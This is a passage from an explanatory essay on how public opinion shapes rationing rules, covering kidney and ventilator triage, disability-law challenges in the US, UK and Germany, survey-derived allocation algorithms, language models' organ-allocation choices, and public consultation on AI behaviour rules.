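However, the ranking depends on the examples. The urgent patient could no longer receive dialysis and would die without a transplant, which one participant described as rare. The nearby patient lived a short drive from the donor. Four days after the exercise opened, OPTN changed the description so that participants would assume the other candidate was a very long flight away. Choosing to put a dying patient first doesn't show how many points a participant thinks a moderately urgent patient should get.

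The written comments were in some ways more useful than the weights. One participant thought the urgency category was "very prone to gaming", and several suggested handling urgent patients as exceptions. Another participant pointed out that children can already expect to live a long time, so comparing childhood with expected survival made little sense. A committee that gave points for both could count children's longer expected survival twice.

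The committee set a goal for each attribute rather than simply putting the participants' weights into a formula, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed how different weights would affect the results, as OPTN explained in January 2025. The committee then chose several policies for further simulation. This method lets a committee see how a weight would affect patients before adopting it, which participants in the 2022 exercise could not do.

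The network already allocates lungs by points, under a system it introduced in 2023. Within months it changed the points for blood type because patients with type O were receiving fewer transplants. Federal officials have since ordered a pause in the work on kidneys, so adults' priority for the best kidneys still depends on the survival score from 2013.

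## Testing a rule against disability and age law: ventilator triage in COVID-19

The kidney committee spent about ten years revising its rule in response to objections. In March 2020, health authorities had weeks at most to write rules for allocating ventilators. COVID-19 had overwhelmed intensive care units in northern Italy, and other countries expected the same. Few authorities had time to consult the public, and disability groups soon complained that some of the rules were discriminatory. Researchers who surveyed the public found majority support for several of the features the groups wanted removed.

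### How a triage protocol works

A triage protocol is an allocation rule for an emergency. Doctors usually start by estimating each patient's chance of surviving the current illness. Many protocols do this with the SOFA score, which rates six organ systems from 0 (working normally) to 4 (failing), so a higher total means a sicker patient. Some protocols add a second score for how long the patient would probably live after recovering. Some exclude certain patients from the start, such as people with advanced dementia, and many have tie-breakers for patients who score the same.

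A model policy that the University of Pittsburgh published in spring 2020 gives points for both kinds of survival. Patients with fewer points have higher priority:

| Points | SOFA score | Life expectancy after recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 6 | – |
| 2 | 6 to 8 | Death expected within five years |
| 3 | 9 to 11 | – |
| 4 | 12 or more | Death expected within one year |

Suppose patient A is 40, was healthy before catching COVID-19 and has a SOFA score of 10. Patient B is 60 and has a SOFA score of 7, but also has a lung disease that will probably be fatal within five years. A gets 3 points. B gets 2 for the SOFA score and 2 for the lung disease, a total of 4. A therefore gets the ventilator, although B is more likely to survive COVID-19. Without the points for life expectancy, B would come first. If the two had tied, the policy would have favoured A for being younger.

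Patients in another state might have faced a different rule or none at all. *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State During the Coronavirus Disease* (Piscitello, Kapania and colleagues, 2020) found that only 26 US states had published guidance on allocating ventilators, and that the guidance varied significantly. *Public voices on tie-breaking criteria and underlying values in COVID-19 triage protocols* (Calderon Ramirez, Farmer and Bouthillier, 2023) reports that six states used youth as the first tie-breaker, five used "first come, first served", and two gave priority to health workers.

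Britain never adopted a national scoring system. Officials apparently rejected a draft that combined age, frailty and other illnesses. The British Medical Association advised doctors to consider a patient's chance of survival and how long treatment would take, but not to decide by age or disability.

### The Maryland forums

Maryland had consulted its residents before COVID-19. *Scarce Resource Allocation During Disasters* (Biddison, Gwon and Schoch-Spana, 2018) describes 15 half-day forums where 324 members of the public and health professionals discussed how to share ventilators in a flu pandemic. The public and the professionals met separately and discussed six possible principles in small groups.

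Participants wanted priority to depend on short-term and long-term survival, but not on those alone. Many were uneasy about taking a ventilator from one patient to give it to another, though 62% accepted that this could sometimes be right. Biddison and colleagues concluded that the values of the public and front-line clinicians sometimes differ from expert guidance in important ways. The state later used the findings in its COVID-19 guidance.

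*Influence of Community and Culture in the Ethical Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in a Pandemic Situation* explains that the researchers repeated the exercise elsewhere because opinions varied across Maryland. Unlike the Maryland groups, participants in a 2009 Minnesota project and at three Canadian town hall meetings did not want life expectancy to affect who got a ventilator. A protocol like Pittsburgh's, which gives points for life expectancy, would therefore have matched the results of some consultations and contradicted others.

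### A survey of forced choices

In May and June 2020, Wilkinson, Zohny and colleagues asked 763 UK adults to imagine being a doctor with one ventilator and two patients who would probably die without it (*Which factors should be included in triage?*, 2020). Respondents could choose either patient or toss a coin. The patients differed in only one respect, so the survey shows which features matter to people but not their relative importance.

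Between 72% and 93% of respondents chose the patient with the better chance of survival, depending on how much the patients' chances differed. When the chances were 51% and 49%, about half chose to toss a coin. Respondents also had to choose a policy knowing that a relative would need a ventilator later that year, but not whether the relative's chances would be good or bad. In that case, 90% chose to treat the patient with the better chance.

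Most respondents also favoured the younger patient when told that both had the same chance of survival and the same life expectancy. Between 71% and 79% did so, depending on whether the patients were aged 55 and 82, 66 and 82, or 55 and 71. This fits the fair innings argument, but frailty also mattered. When the choice was between a frail 66-year-old and a less frail 82-year-old, 44% chose the older patient and 31% the younger.

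Answers about disability depended on what the disability was. In three of the four comparisons, roughly as many people chose to toss a coin as chose the patient with less or no disability. In the fourth, 74% chose a patient without a disability over one with a profound learning disability, although both were equally likely to survive.

Respondents also considered other people's needs. Eighty per cent chose a patient with three young children over one without dependants, and 63% chose a health worker over someone who worked from home in a non-essential job. UK guidance did not give priority to parents. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that professional bodies should consider adding factors like these if they want to reflect public values, but accept that a survey cannot settle whether a factor is ethical.

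### Rating features one at a time

Chan, Schaich Borg and colleagues found less clear support for maximising benefit in two later UK surveys, reported in *Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?* (2022). The first asked 525 people to name features that doctors should or should not consider. People most often said doctors should consider age (81%), followed by general health (73%) and the prospect of recovery (72%). The instructions had used age as an example, which may have prompted people to name it. Most people who explained their answer treated age as a sign of something medical, such as life expectancy. Dependants came up in 36% of answers. The features people most often said doctors should not consider were race (56%), gender (45%) and economic status (41%).

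In the second survey, 505 people said whether each of 30 features should count for a patient, against them or neither. Only 21% thought being older should count against a patient, and the average rating was slightly in older patients' favour. For disability, 37% said it should count in a patient's favour, 20% against and 43% neither. A majority (57%) thought having several dependants should count in a patient's favour.

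Two surveys in the same country, taken within six months of each other, found first a strong preference for younger patients and then a slight preference for older ones. People may have been less worried about shortages by the second survey, in November and December 2020, but the form of the question probably explains more of the difference. Someone who thinks age should not count can say so on a rating scale, but may still choose the younger patient when there is one ventilator for a 55-year-old and an 82-year-old. Chan and colleagues make the same point about disability, noting that people who gave a neutral rating might have decided against a disabled patient if they had been forced to choose.

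Respondents disagreed even about a low chance of survival when they rated it on its own. 51% counted it against a patient and 28% counted it in the patient's favour, perhaps because some saw that patient as worse off. 86% favoured patients who would die very soon without a ventilator, which describes most people who need one. Averages like these would be a poor basis for a points system, because the same very sick patient can gain points for being near death and lose them for being unlikely to recover.

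### Tie-breakers around the world

Calderon Ramirez and colleagues reviewed 20 public consultations on COVID-19 triage, mostly online surveys, published between 2020 and 2022. Just under half of the consultations supported breaking ties in favour of people who had lived through fewer stages of life. Each consultation counts equally in that figure, whether it had 22 participants or 5,175.

Of the three consultations that included deliberation, two produced objections to using age. A British group thought it unfair to distinguish between patients whose ages differed by 20 years, and participants in Thailand feared discrimination against elderly people. The Thai participants also rejected ranking patients by value to society, and some religious representatives argued that every life has the same value. Both groups had only about 20 members, and one of the surveys also found opposition to using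 age, so this is weak evidence that discussion makes people less willing to favour the young.

Some majority preferences would be awkward for any public authority to follow. Several surveys found that people would put their own country's citizens before foreigners, and others found that people would give lower priority to those with criminal records.

### The complaints in the United States and Britain

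In March 2020, disability groups complained to the US health department's Office for Civil Rights about a 2010 Alabama plan that let hospitals refuse ventilators to people with profound intellectual disabilities or moderate to severe dementia. Alabama had issued new guidelines that February, but it was unclear whether the old plan still applied. The office closed the case on 8 April, after the state withdrew the plan and agreed not to include similar provisions in future. Officials had also questioned the plan's references to age, the same kind of concern that ended age matching for kidneys.

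Alabama's withdrawn plan excluded people with profound intellectual disabilities. In Wilkinson and colleagues' survey, 74% of respondents ranked this group below a patient without a disability. Alabama could have cited a survey like this as public support for giving these patients lower priority, but not for refusing them a ventilator when nobody else needed it.

Complaints about other states led to changes in how hospitals would score patients. Pennsylvania agreed to stop automatically lowering people's priority because of particular disabilities, and to assess each patient individually. Utah removed long-term life expectancy from its criteria in August 2020. Without that criterion, patient B would get the ventilator instead of patient A. These cases ended in agreements with the Office for Civil Rights, so no court decided how much of this change the law required.

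A score for short-term survival can also put disabled people at a disadvantage. Part of the SOFA score depends on how well a patient speaks and responds. Someone who is fully alert but has never been able to speak can get two extra points. If this raised their SOFA total from 5 to 7, they would go from 1 point to 2 on the Pittsburgh scale without being any sicker. In revised plans, some states told hospitals to allow for such differences.

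In England, the dispute was over within a week. In critical care guidance published on 20 March 2020, NICE told doctors to assess adults for frailty. The scale it recommended measures how much help a person needs with everyday life, so a healthy 30-year-old who needs help with washing and dressing could be rated as frail. Disability groups objected, and lawyers threatened to take NICE to court. On 25 March, NICE told doctors not to use the scale for younger people or for people with stable long-term disabilities, learning disabilities or autism.

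NICE kept the scale for older patients, for whom doctors had better evidence that frailty predicts survival. But in the UK survey, 60–69% chose the less frail patient in most comparisons, even though both patients had the same life expectancy and chance of survival.

The US health department wrote more general limits into a 2024 rule under section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, which bans disability discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. Hospitals and other recipients may not deny treatment because they believe a disabled person's life is worth less. They also may not deny it based on a measure that gives less value to extending life because of disability. The government objected to Oregon's list on similar grounds in 1992. The 2024 rule still lets doctors decline a treatment they do not expect to work.

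### Germany's constitutional court

Germany had no law on triage when the pandemic began. Nine people with disabilities filed a complaint with the Federal Constitutional Court in June 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *German Court Orders Protection of People with Disabilities in Triage Decisions* (2022). They argued that the lack of a law left them at risk of discrimination.

On 16 December 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that parliament had failed in its duty to protect disabled people and had to act as soon as possible. Its press release, *The legislator must take effective measures* (2021), explains the reasoning. Doctors' associations had recommended against giving anyone lower priority for being disabled, but had also listed frailty and serious existing illnesses as signs that treatment might fail. The court feared that doctors would confuse a disability with such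 an illness, or assume that disabled patients would do worse. Experts had told it that doctors often misjudge disabled people's lives.

The Federal Constitutional Court accepted survival as a criterion, but only the chance of surviving the present illness. Patient B's lung disease would therefore count only if it made death from COVID-19 more likely. The court left the method to parliament, which could set criteria, require more than one person to make each decision, or improve training. It also reminded parliament of its duty to protect the lives of other patients.

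Parliament responded in December 2022 with section 5c of the Protection Against Infection Act (Library of Congress, *Germany*, 2025). Doctors could choose between patients only by their current, short-term chance of survival. The statute expressly barred them from using disability, age or frailty. Two doctors with at least two years' experience of intensive care generally had to examine the patients independently and agree. Once a patient had a ventilator, doctors could not take it away to treat someone with a better chance of survival.

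Fourteen emergency and intensive care doctors challenged the statute with the support of their union, the Marburger Bund. The union said the law forced doctors into decisions that went against their professional ethics and caused them severe conflicts of conscience, according to *Ärzteverband reicht Verfassungsbeschwerde gegen Triage-Regel ein*.

The doctors won their challenge to section 5c. The ruling of 23 September 2025, published in the Bundesgesetzblatt as *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), declares the section void because it is incompatible with the constitutional freedom to practise an occupation. The court found that the federal parliament had no power to regulate triage, which was a matter for Germany's 16 states. According to the Deutscher Behindertenrat, an alliance of disability organisations, the court reasoned that the statute dealt with the consequences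 of a pandemic and did not help to fight it. Two of the eight judges dissented.

The ruling did not decide whether the statute's criteria were acceptable, and the Library of Congress notes that the duty to protect disabled people still stands. An article on Verfassungsblog (2025), a site for constitutional lawyers, mocks the court for telling "the legislator" to act and then announcing four years later that it had addressed the wrong one. In *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), the federal and state disability commissioners (Beauftragte von Bund und Ländern für die Belange von Menschen mit Behinderungen) called on the states to agree on uniform rules immediately. In December 2025 the states were still discussing a joint approach, according to the Senat von Berlin's *Triage-Regelungen des Infektionsschutzgesetzes für verfassungswidrig erklärt* (2025).

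### Majorities, rights and lives

Section 5c was in force for less than three years, but it shows how far a law can depart from majority opinion. The survey figures below come from Wilkinson and colleagues' British respondents. Germans may have answered differently, since an earlier German survey found little support for using age to set priorities in health care.

| Patient whom respondents favoured | Share choosing that patient | Under section 5c |
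|---|---|---|
| Better chance of survival | 72–93% | Allowed, for the present illness |
| Shorter treatment | 88–94% | Not allowed |
| Longer life expectancy | 78–83% | Not allowed |
| Has young children | 80% | Not allowed |
| Younger | 71–79% | Banned by name |
| No disability, compared with profound learning disability | 74% | Banned by name |
| Less frail | 60–69% | Banned by name |
| Newly arrived with a better chance than a patient already on the ventilator | 58–86% | Banned |

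Disability groups argue that the size of these majorities is irrelevant because anti-discrimination law exists to protect people whom a majority might otherwise sacrifice. A right that could be overridden whenever 74% of survey respondents disagreed would be of little use. The surveys suggest that much of the public accepts this principle in other cases. When the two patients differed only in race, 66% of Wilkinson and colleagues' respondents chose to toss a coin.

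Critics of strict rules reply that more people will die if doctors ignore the factors that determine how many patients they can save. This is a weak objection to banning the use of disability itself, because choosing the disabled patient when two patients are equally likely to survive does not lead to more deaths. Ignoring long-term life expectancy reduces the years of life saved, but not the number of lives. In the earlier example, treating patient B instead of patient A gives a better chance that someone survives COVID-19.

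The objection is much stronger when patients need treatment for different lengths of time. Suppose one patient needs a ventilator for ten weeks, while ten others, arriving a week apart, need it for one week each. If each has a 50% chance of surviving with it and no chance without it, treating the first patient saves half a life on average and treating the others saves five. A rule based only on each patient's chance of survival gives all eleven equal priority. Disability groups could answer that some people need longer treatment because of a disability, so counting time would indirectly disadvantage them. Both that disadvantage and the loss of several other patients are real harms.

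The ban on moving ventilators could also lead to more deaths. If a patient on a ventilator has a 10% chance of survival and a new arrival has an 80% chance, leaving the machine where it is saves 0.7 fewer lives on average than moving it. According to another Verfassungsblog article, which supports the doctors' case, the ban made Germany's other triage rules practically irrelevant. Patients rarely arrive at the same moment, so in a full hospital the ventilators would go to whoever came first.

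Public opinion on this question is less settled than the British figures suggest. Chan and colleagues found that 52% of respondents thought already being on the only ventilator should count in a patient's favour, and only 15% thought it should count against them. A disabled person might avoid going to hospital for fear of losing a ventilator to someone with better prospects. A state that wanted to address both concerns could let doctors reassign a ventilator only when the difference in short-term survival is large, and bar them from taking one that a patient brought from home.

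## Building public preferences into allocation algorithms

Health authorities that consulted the public about rationing nearly always had a committee decide how to use the answers in setting the rule. Some computer scientists have tried to use people's answers more directly. They ask people to choose between imaginary patients, estimate from the choices how much weight people give to each patient characteristic, and put those weights into software that allocates kidneys. More recently, researchers have tested whether language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, make the same choices as people.

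### The kidney exchange experiment

Many patients who need a kidney have a friend or relative who is willing to donate one but is not a match. In a kidney exchange, two or more of these pairs swap donors. Surgeons do all the operations at the same time so that no donor can back out after their patient has received a kidney. This keeps swaps small, but a large exchange still has too many possible combinations for staff to compare by hand. Exchanges in the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands therefore use algorithms, which usually give some transplants more weight than others. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) reports that committees often set these weights in an opaque and ad hoc way.

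Freedman and colleagues tried to get the weights from the public instead. They first asked 100 people online to name four features of patients that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age was the most popular feature to include (80 mentions for and 10 against), followed by health-related behaviour such as diet and drug use (53 and 5) and general health (44 and 9). The instructions had given age as an example, which probably raised its total. The researchers kept these three features. Criminal record also had more supporters than opponents (9 and 4), and they excluded it only because few people mentioned it.

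Next, 289 other people chose between patients who differed in age, drinking before diagnosis (one drink a month or five a day) and general health (no other major problem, or skin cancer in remission). With two options for each feature, there were eight types of patient and 28 possible pairs, and everyone judged all 28. The researchers then fitted a score to each type, using the model

probability of choosing A over B = A's score ÷ (A's score + B's score)

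| Age | Drinking | Other health | Share of comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | Healthy | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | Past cancer | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | Heavy | Healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | Healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | Heavy | Past cancer | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | Past cancer | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | Heavy | Healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70 | Heavy | Past cancer | 6% | 0.003 |

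For example, the model predicts that about 60% of the time (0.103 ÷ 0.173), people would choose a healthy 30-year-old heavy drinker over a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drinks.

The algorithm uses the scores only to break ties. It first finds the largest number of patients who could receive a kidney, then picks the set of swaps with the highest total score among those that reach this number. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor with type B, while two other patients have type B and donors with type A. Either of the two could swap with the first patient, but not both. A standard algorithm chooses between them arbitrarily, while the new one chooses the patient with the higher score.

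In simulations of five years of daily matching, both algorithms matched about 62% of pairs. The standard algorithm matched all eight patient types at about the same rate, while the new one matched the top type nearly twice as often as the bottom type. Almost all of the difference was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB.

The researchers then replaced the scores with nearly equal ones, running from 1 down to 0.993 in the same order. The results hardly changed, which shows that they depended on the order of the types rather than the exact weights. This is encouraging because surveys agree better on the direction of a preference than on its size. But the result depends on using the scores only as a tie-breaker. If the algorithm could accept fewer transplants to help higher-scoring patients, one patient of the top type (1.000) would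 outweigh four who differed only in having had skin cancer (4 × 0.236 = 0.944). The researchers ruled this out because they had not asked respondents about different numbers of patients, as they would have in a person trade-off.

Freedman and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept and do not recommend using its weights. The participants may not have represented the public, and they could not ask an expert what skin cancer in remission means for a patient's prospects. A real exchange would also need to distinguish more than two ages, and the researchers would want patients, donors and surgeons to help set the weights.

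The scores may also mix blame for drinking with doubts about how long the new kidney would last. Official rules mostly treat those two reasons differently.

### How people reach a decision

Later researchers have questioned whether a list of weights can describe people's judgements at all. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) pointed out that earlier kidney studies had looked only at strict preferences, and studied indecision instead. Other researchers found that people often change their answers when asked the same question again.

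For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, researchers interviewed 20 Americans in 2024 and asked them to explain their choices between kidney patients. Participants did several things that a fixed weighting cannot represent:

- Some cared whether a patient had dependants, but not how many.
- Some counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had said that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average.
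- Some ignored small differences, even in features they thought important.
- Some decided on one feature, such as years of life gained, and looked at others only if the patients were close on it.
- Some let one feature change the importance of another, for instance by counting dependants only if the patient was young.

A fixed weight gives every extra unit the same value, so it can't represent the view that one child should count as much as five years of waiting and a second should add nothing. A weight of five years per child gives too much credit for the second child, while a weight of two and a half years gives too little for the first. A programmer could record only whether a patient has children, but that would misrepresent participants who care about the number.

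Four participants changed their minds during the interview. One had said a patient's working hours should not matter, then started using them as a sign of quality of life. Most participants thought weighing up features was a good description of what they did, but they could say only which features mattered more, not by how much.

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built a model that learns how each person treats individual features before combining them. They tested it on the choices of 55 people from Boerstler and colleagues' studies. It predicted 90% of choices in both studies, while a model with ordinary fixed weights predicted 90% in one and 89% in the other. Different ways of deciding evidently lead to the same choice most of the time.

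The new model's main advantage is that people can check it. For one participant, it showed that having one dependant counted about as much as having two, and that years of life gained mattered only when a patient had no dependants. The participant could say whether this was right. Cousins and colleagues think such checks are especially valuable where there is no "ground truth" to test a model against, though they have not yet studied whether users understand and trust these models.

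### Language models and human choices

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) compared people's choices with those of nine language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model answered each of 14 questions 60 times, choosing between patients who differed in age, drinking or number of dependants. The models mostly agreed with the human majority when only age or drinking differed. They agreed less about dependants, and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to choose the patient with fewer.

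The models also combined features differently from people. On the 28 pairs from the kidney exchange study, people generally put youth ahead of light drinking, while many models did the reverse. Two DeepSeek models chose the younger patient regardless of the other features. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku normally put drinking first, but put age first when given each question without the earlier questions and answers, so language models evidently have framing effects too.

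People went against the majority choice 17.3% of the time, while individual models departed from their own usual choice only 0.2% to 6.2% of the time. One person's answers would also vary less than a crowd's, but Dickerson and colleagues think the comparison is fair because users would query the same model repeatedly. When the researchers added a coin flip as an option, people chose it on most questions and the models rarely did.

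The researchers then fine-tuned existing models, training them further on 30 decisions from each of 132 people (3,960 in all), and tested whether the models could predict ten more decisions from each person. The table also includes a decision tree, a simple chart of branching questions, that the researchers fitted to the same data.

| Model | Two patients only: before | After | With coin flip: before | After |
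|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 54.3% | 69.3% | 40.9% | 57.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.9% | 73.6% | 45.9% | 59.4% |
| Qwen-3-14B | 58.0% | 76.7% | 45.2% | 65.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.1% | 72.1% | 41.4% | 56.4% |
| Decision tree | – | 77.6% | – | 64.4% |

Fine-tuning clearly helped, but the decision tree did about as well as the best language model, and people can read a small tree. The language models also learned to flip coins, but often did so in the wrong cases. More than 60% of their coin flips came where the person had chosen a patient, and they did not flip one in more than 75% of the cases where the person had. The improvement may not extend to other kinds of allocation. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) studied fairness judgements about sharing scarce resources and found it difficult to align models with people by fine-tuning on current datasets.

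Newer models can be much more likely to leave the choice to chance. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 models in 19 configurations, with some models run both with and without extended reasoning. In one case, two patients needed the same kidney, and one had a history of heavy drinking, drug use or smoking but had since stopped. Among people, 67.6% gave the kidney to the patient without that history, and most of the rest wanted to decide at random. Reasoning models chose that patient 9.4% of the time and non-reasoning models 24.7%, and most configurations opted for a random choice in nearly every response.

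The models rated the patient as highly responsible for the behaviour, as people did (an average of 4.43 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.42). But they rated using the behaviour to decide as more unfair than people did (5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.9).

Hosseini and colleagues attribute the contrast with the earlier coin-flip result to the scenario, in which the two patients differed only in a way that the models would not act on. Changing the wording to "flip a coin" made no real difference. The scenario is a plausible explanation, but most of the models were also newer, which could also have contributed. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) found a similar leaning in 11 models, which most often favoured justice over other ethical principles, such as patient benefit, and tended to interpret justice as equal distribution.

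### What counts as success

The newer models' answers matched the survey poorly on the question about drinking, drugs and smoking. But they were closer than the public's answers to official rules such as the American Medical Association's ethics code, which reject blame as a criterion. Fine-tuning the models on the survey would improve the match by training them to consider blame, which the code forbids. Hosseini and colleagues do not endorse either side, because people disagree about whether behaviour should count.

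Accuracy in predicting survey answers is an attractive test of a model because researchers can measure it, but using it assumes that the survey answers are correct. A model trained on forced choices also learns the effects of the survey's wording and its list of features. If the kidney exchange researchers had prompted people with criminal record instead of age, criminal record might well have ended up in the algorithm.

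High accuracy can also hide disagreement. On Dickerson and colleagues' 14 questions, a model that always gave the majority's answer would have matched about 83% of human responses without ever representing the minority. They recommend that systems show several plausible answers and how common each one is, and that developers say whose values a model represents and how they collected those values. This would be more honest than giving a single answer, though someone would still have to choose which patient gets the kidney.

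### Learned weights or a written rule

The case for learning weights from people is strongest when the alternative is a committee that sets them in private. An algorithm with fixed weights treats identical patients identically, while people sometimes don't. Researchers can publish the weights and simulate their effects before anyone uses them. They can also leave out features such as race, though Freedman and colleagues warn that subtler biases could remain.

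But a learned weight doesn't come with a reason. A 70-year-old who loses a tie could learn that their patient type scored 0.070 because of how 289 people answered a survey, but not why they should accept that score. Daniels and Sabin's conditions for a fair process require such a reason and a way to challenge it. If a written rule counts drinking only when it makes the transplant likely to fail, a patient can argue that their drinking won't, whereas with a learned weight they could only dispute the survey.

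Weights can also be written rules, as in the published table of points for lungs in the United States. A committee could treat learned weights as a first draft, give a reason for each one it keeps, and publish the result for comment. This would be much harder with a fine-tuned language model, because the learned preferences are spread across millions or billions of numbers that nobody can read as a rule.

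Training an algorithm on past allocation decisions instead of surveys would not avoid the problem. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) warns that models trained on historical outcomes can reproduce bias, and notes socioeconomic disparities in past organ allocation. It proposes that an expert or a language model check each rule against clinical references and recommend whether to decide, deviate or defer further.

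Most of the 20 people in the kidney interviews thought AI could be useful, but 17 wanted caution and substantial human oversight. One participant liked the idea that they could follow a computer's answer and "not have to feel regret or guilt about it". A hospital that adopted an algorithm for that reason would still owe patients an explanation.

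## Writing behaviour rules for AI models from public opinion

Software that allocates kidneys makes one kind of decision, but a chatbot such as Claude or ChatGPT has to respond to requests for medical advice, campaign speeches, erotic fiction and almost anything else. Developers therefore write behaviour rules, the principles they use to decide how a model should respond. Anthropic calls its rules a constitution, and OpenAI calls its the Model Spec. Employees write most of both documents, but both companies have also asked members of the public what such rules should contain.

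### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked Americans to help choose rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, which recruited a sample of 1,002 people that resembled US adults in age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

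The organisers supplied 21 starting statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. They later removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they thought this kind of training could not achieve, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". That left 275 statements. They also admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because others had submitted confused or irrelevant statements during trials. Screening participants made the answers more usable, but it excluded people who may be affected by AI but haven't followed the subject.

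To choose among the 275, the researchers used a score called group-aware consensus. Polis sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, and the score multiplied the two groups' estimated levels of support:

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

Suppose 80% of participants are in group A and the rest are in group B. If everyone in A and half of B agree with a statement, it has 90% support overall but scores only 0.5. A statement supported by 86% of each group scores 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would have entered the constitution. Most health care surveys use averages and medians, which don't protect minorities in this way.

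The researchers chose 0.723 as the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own. Nothing about public opinion made that number the right one. NICE had similarly set its severity weights to match the average weight under its old rule.

The score also favours statements that hardly anyone would oppose. Two of the rejected statements were that AI should put the common good before individual rights and that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare. Neither had enough support in both groups, so the constitution left both out, though a model may well have to deal with the disagreement between them.

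Researchers then merged similar statements and rewrote them for training, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". During training, a model compares pairs of responses and picks the one that fits a principle better, and the chatbot learns from those choices. Anthropic trained one small model on the public constitution and an otherwise identical model on the company's own constitution.

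About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested. When researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why the evidence shows the landing was real, while the standard model declined to answer. On political survey questions, though, the public model's answers matched every political group's less closely than the standard model's did, apparently because it refused more often to give an opinion. A model that follows the rules people want therefore doesn't necessarily share their opinions.

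Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* says that using the same training prompts for both models was probably a mistake, because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of those prompts. The researchers also had no direct way to measure whether either model followed its constitution.

### OpenAI's study of model answers

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study that asked people to rank answers instead of asking them for principles. The participants were about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, and all could read English. Each person reviewed five to 20 prompts on subjects where values differ, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking.

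OpenAI then had one of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most of the disagreement was about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is hard to interpret. The model had already learned from data on human preferences, so it may have partly predicted what people like instead of what the rules require. OpenAI also accepts that a different model could interpret the rules differently. The choice of prompts matters too, since more prompts about sexual content would probably have lowered the average.

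Researchers used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed rule changes. A reasoning model drafted changes and kept those that brought the rankings closer to people's, and a researcher read the responses and drafted changes by hand. The researcher inferred that people would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method had missed.

OpenAI's internal reviewers then decided what to do with the proposals. A consultancy's summary of the study, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), gives an example of each outcome:

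- Adopted: a clarification that the model may write political content for a broad audience, whichever politician, party or topic it concerns, if the content does not exploit the characteristics of particular people to manipulate them.
- Deferred: allowing erotica for consenting adults. Many participants supported this and OpenAI had already intended to allow it, but the company wanted more work on safeguards first.
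- Set aside: allowing more political content tailored to particular audiences. Many participants wanted this too, but OpenAI considered the risk of large-scale individual targeting too great.

The adopted change clarified what the existing principles meant. OpenAI says it is less likely to accept changes to rules that rank higher in its hierarchy. In these cases, at least, public opinion had the most effect when it called for only small changes.

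A follow-up study, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), examined people's reasons and published the criteria that participants had written and rated for 986 prompts. Some criteria contradicted each other. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to avoid moral or religious commentary, while another was to include the Islamic context.

The researchers also tested whether scores based on the criteria could predict how 982 people would rank new answers. The scores predicted an individual's choice between two answers just over 60% of the time, but matched the group's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs. A rule built from such criteria could therefore match the group's overall preferences fairly well and still disappoint many of its members.

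### Current rules and later proposals

Anthropic's current constitution came mainly from its own staff. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) thanks colleagues and external reviewers, and lists several Claude models as contributors. Willison (2026), a technology blogger, counted 15 outside reviewers, including two Catholic clergymen. Frazier (2026) points out in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* that no formal democratic oversight shaped the document.

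The constitution gives much fuller explanations than the list of principles in the 2023 experiment. Askell and colleagues generally prefer cultivating good judgement to imposing strict rules, and they try to give reasons for the rules they keep. Some critics want a different source of authority. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, quoted in Belshaw's *Claude's Constitution and the trap of corporate AI ethics*, describes the constitution's norms as private and top-down. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*, recommend tying the constitution's ethical terms to human rights law.

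Any OpenAI employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and people from several departments approve the final version, according to the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The company says many changes came from public feedback, partly through forms and published criticism. These channels resemble a public comment period.

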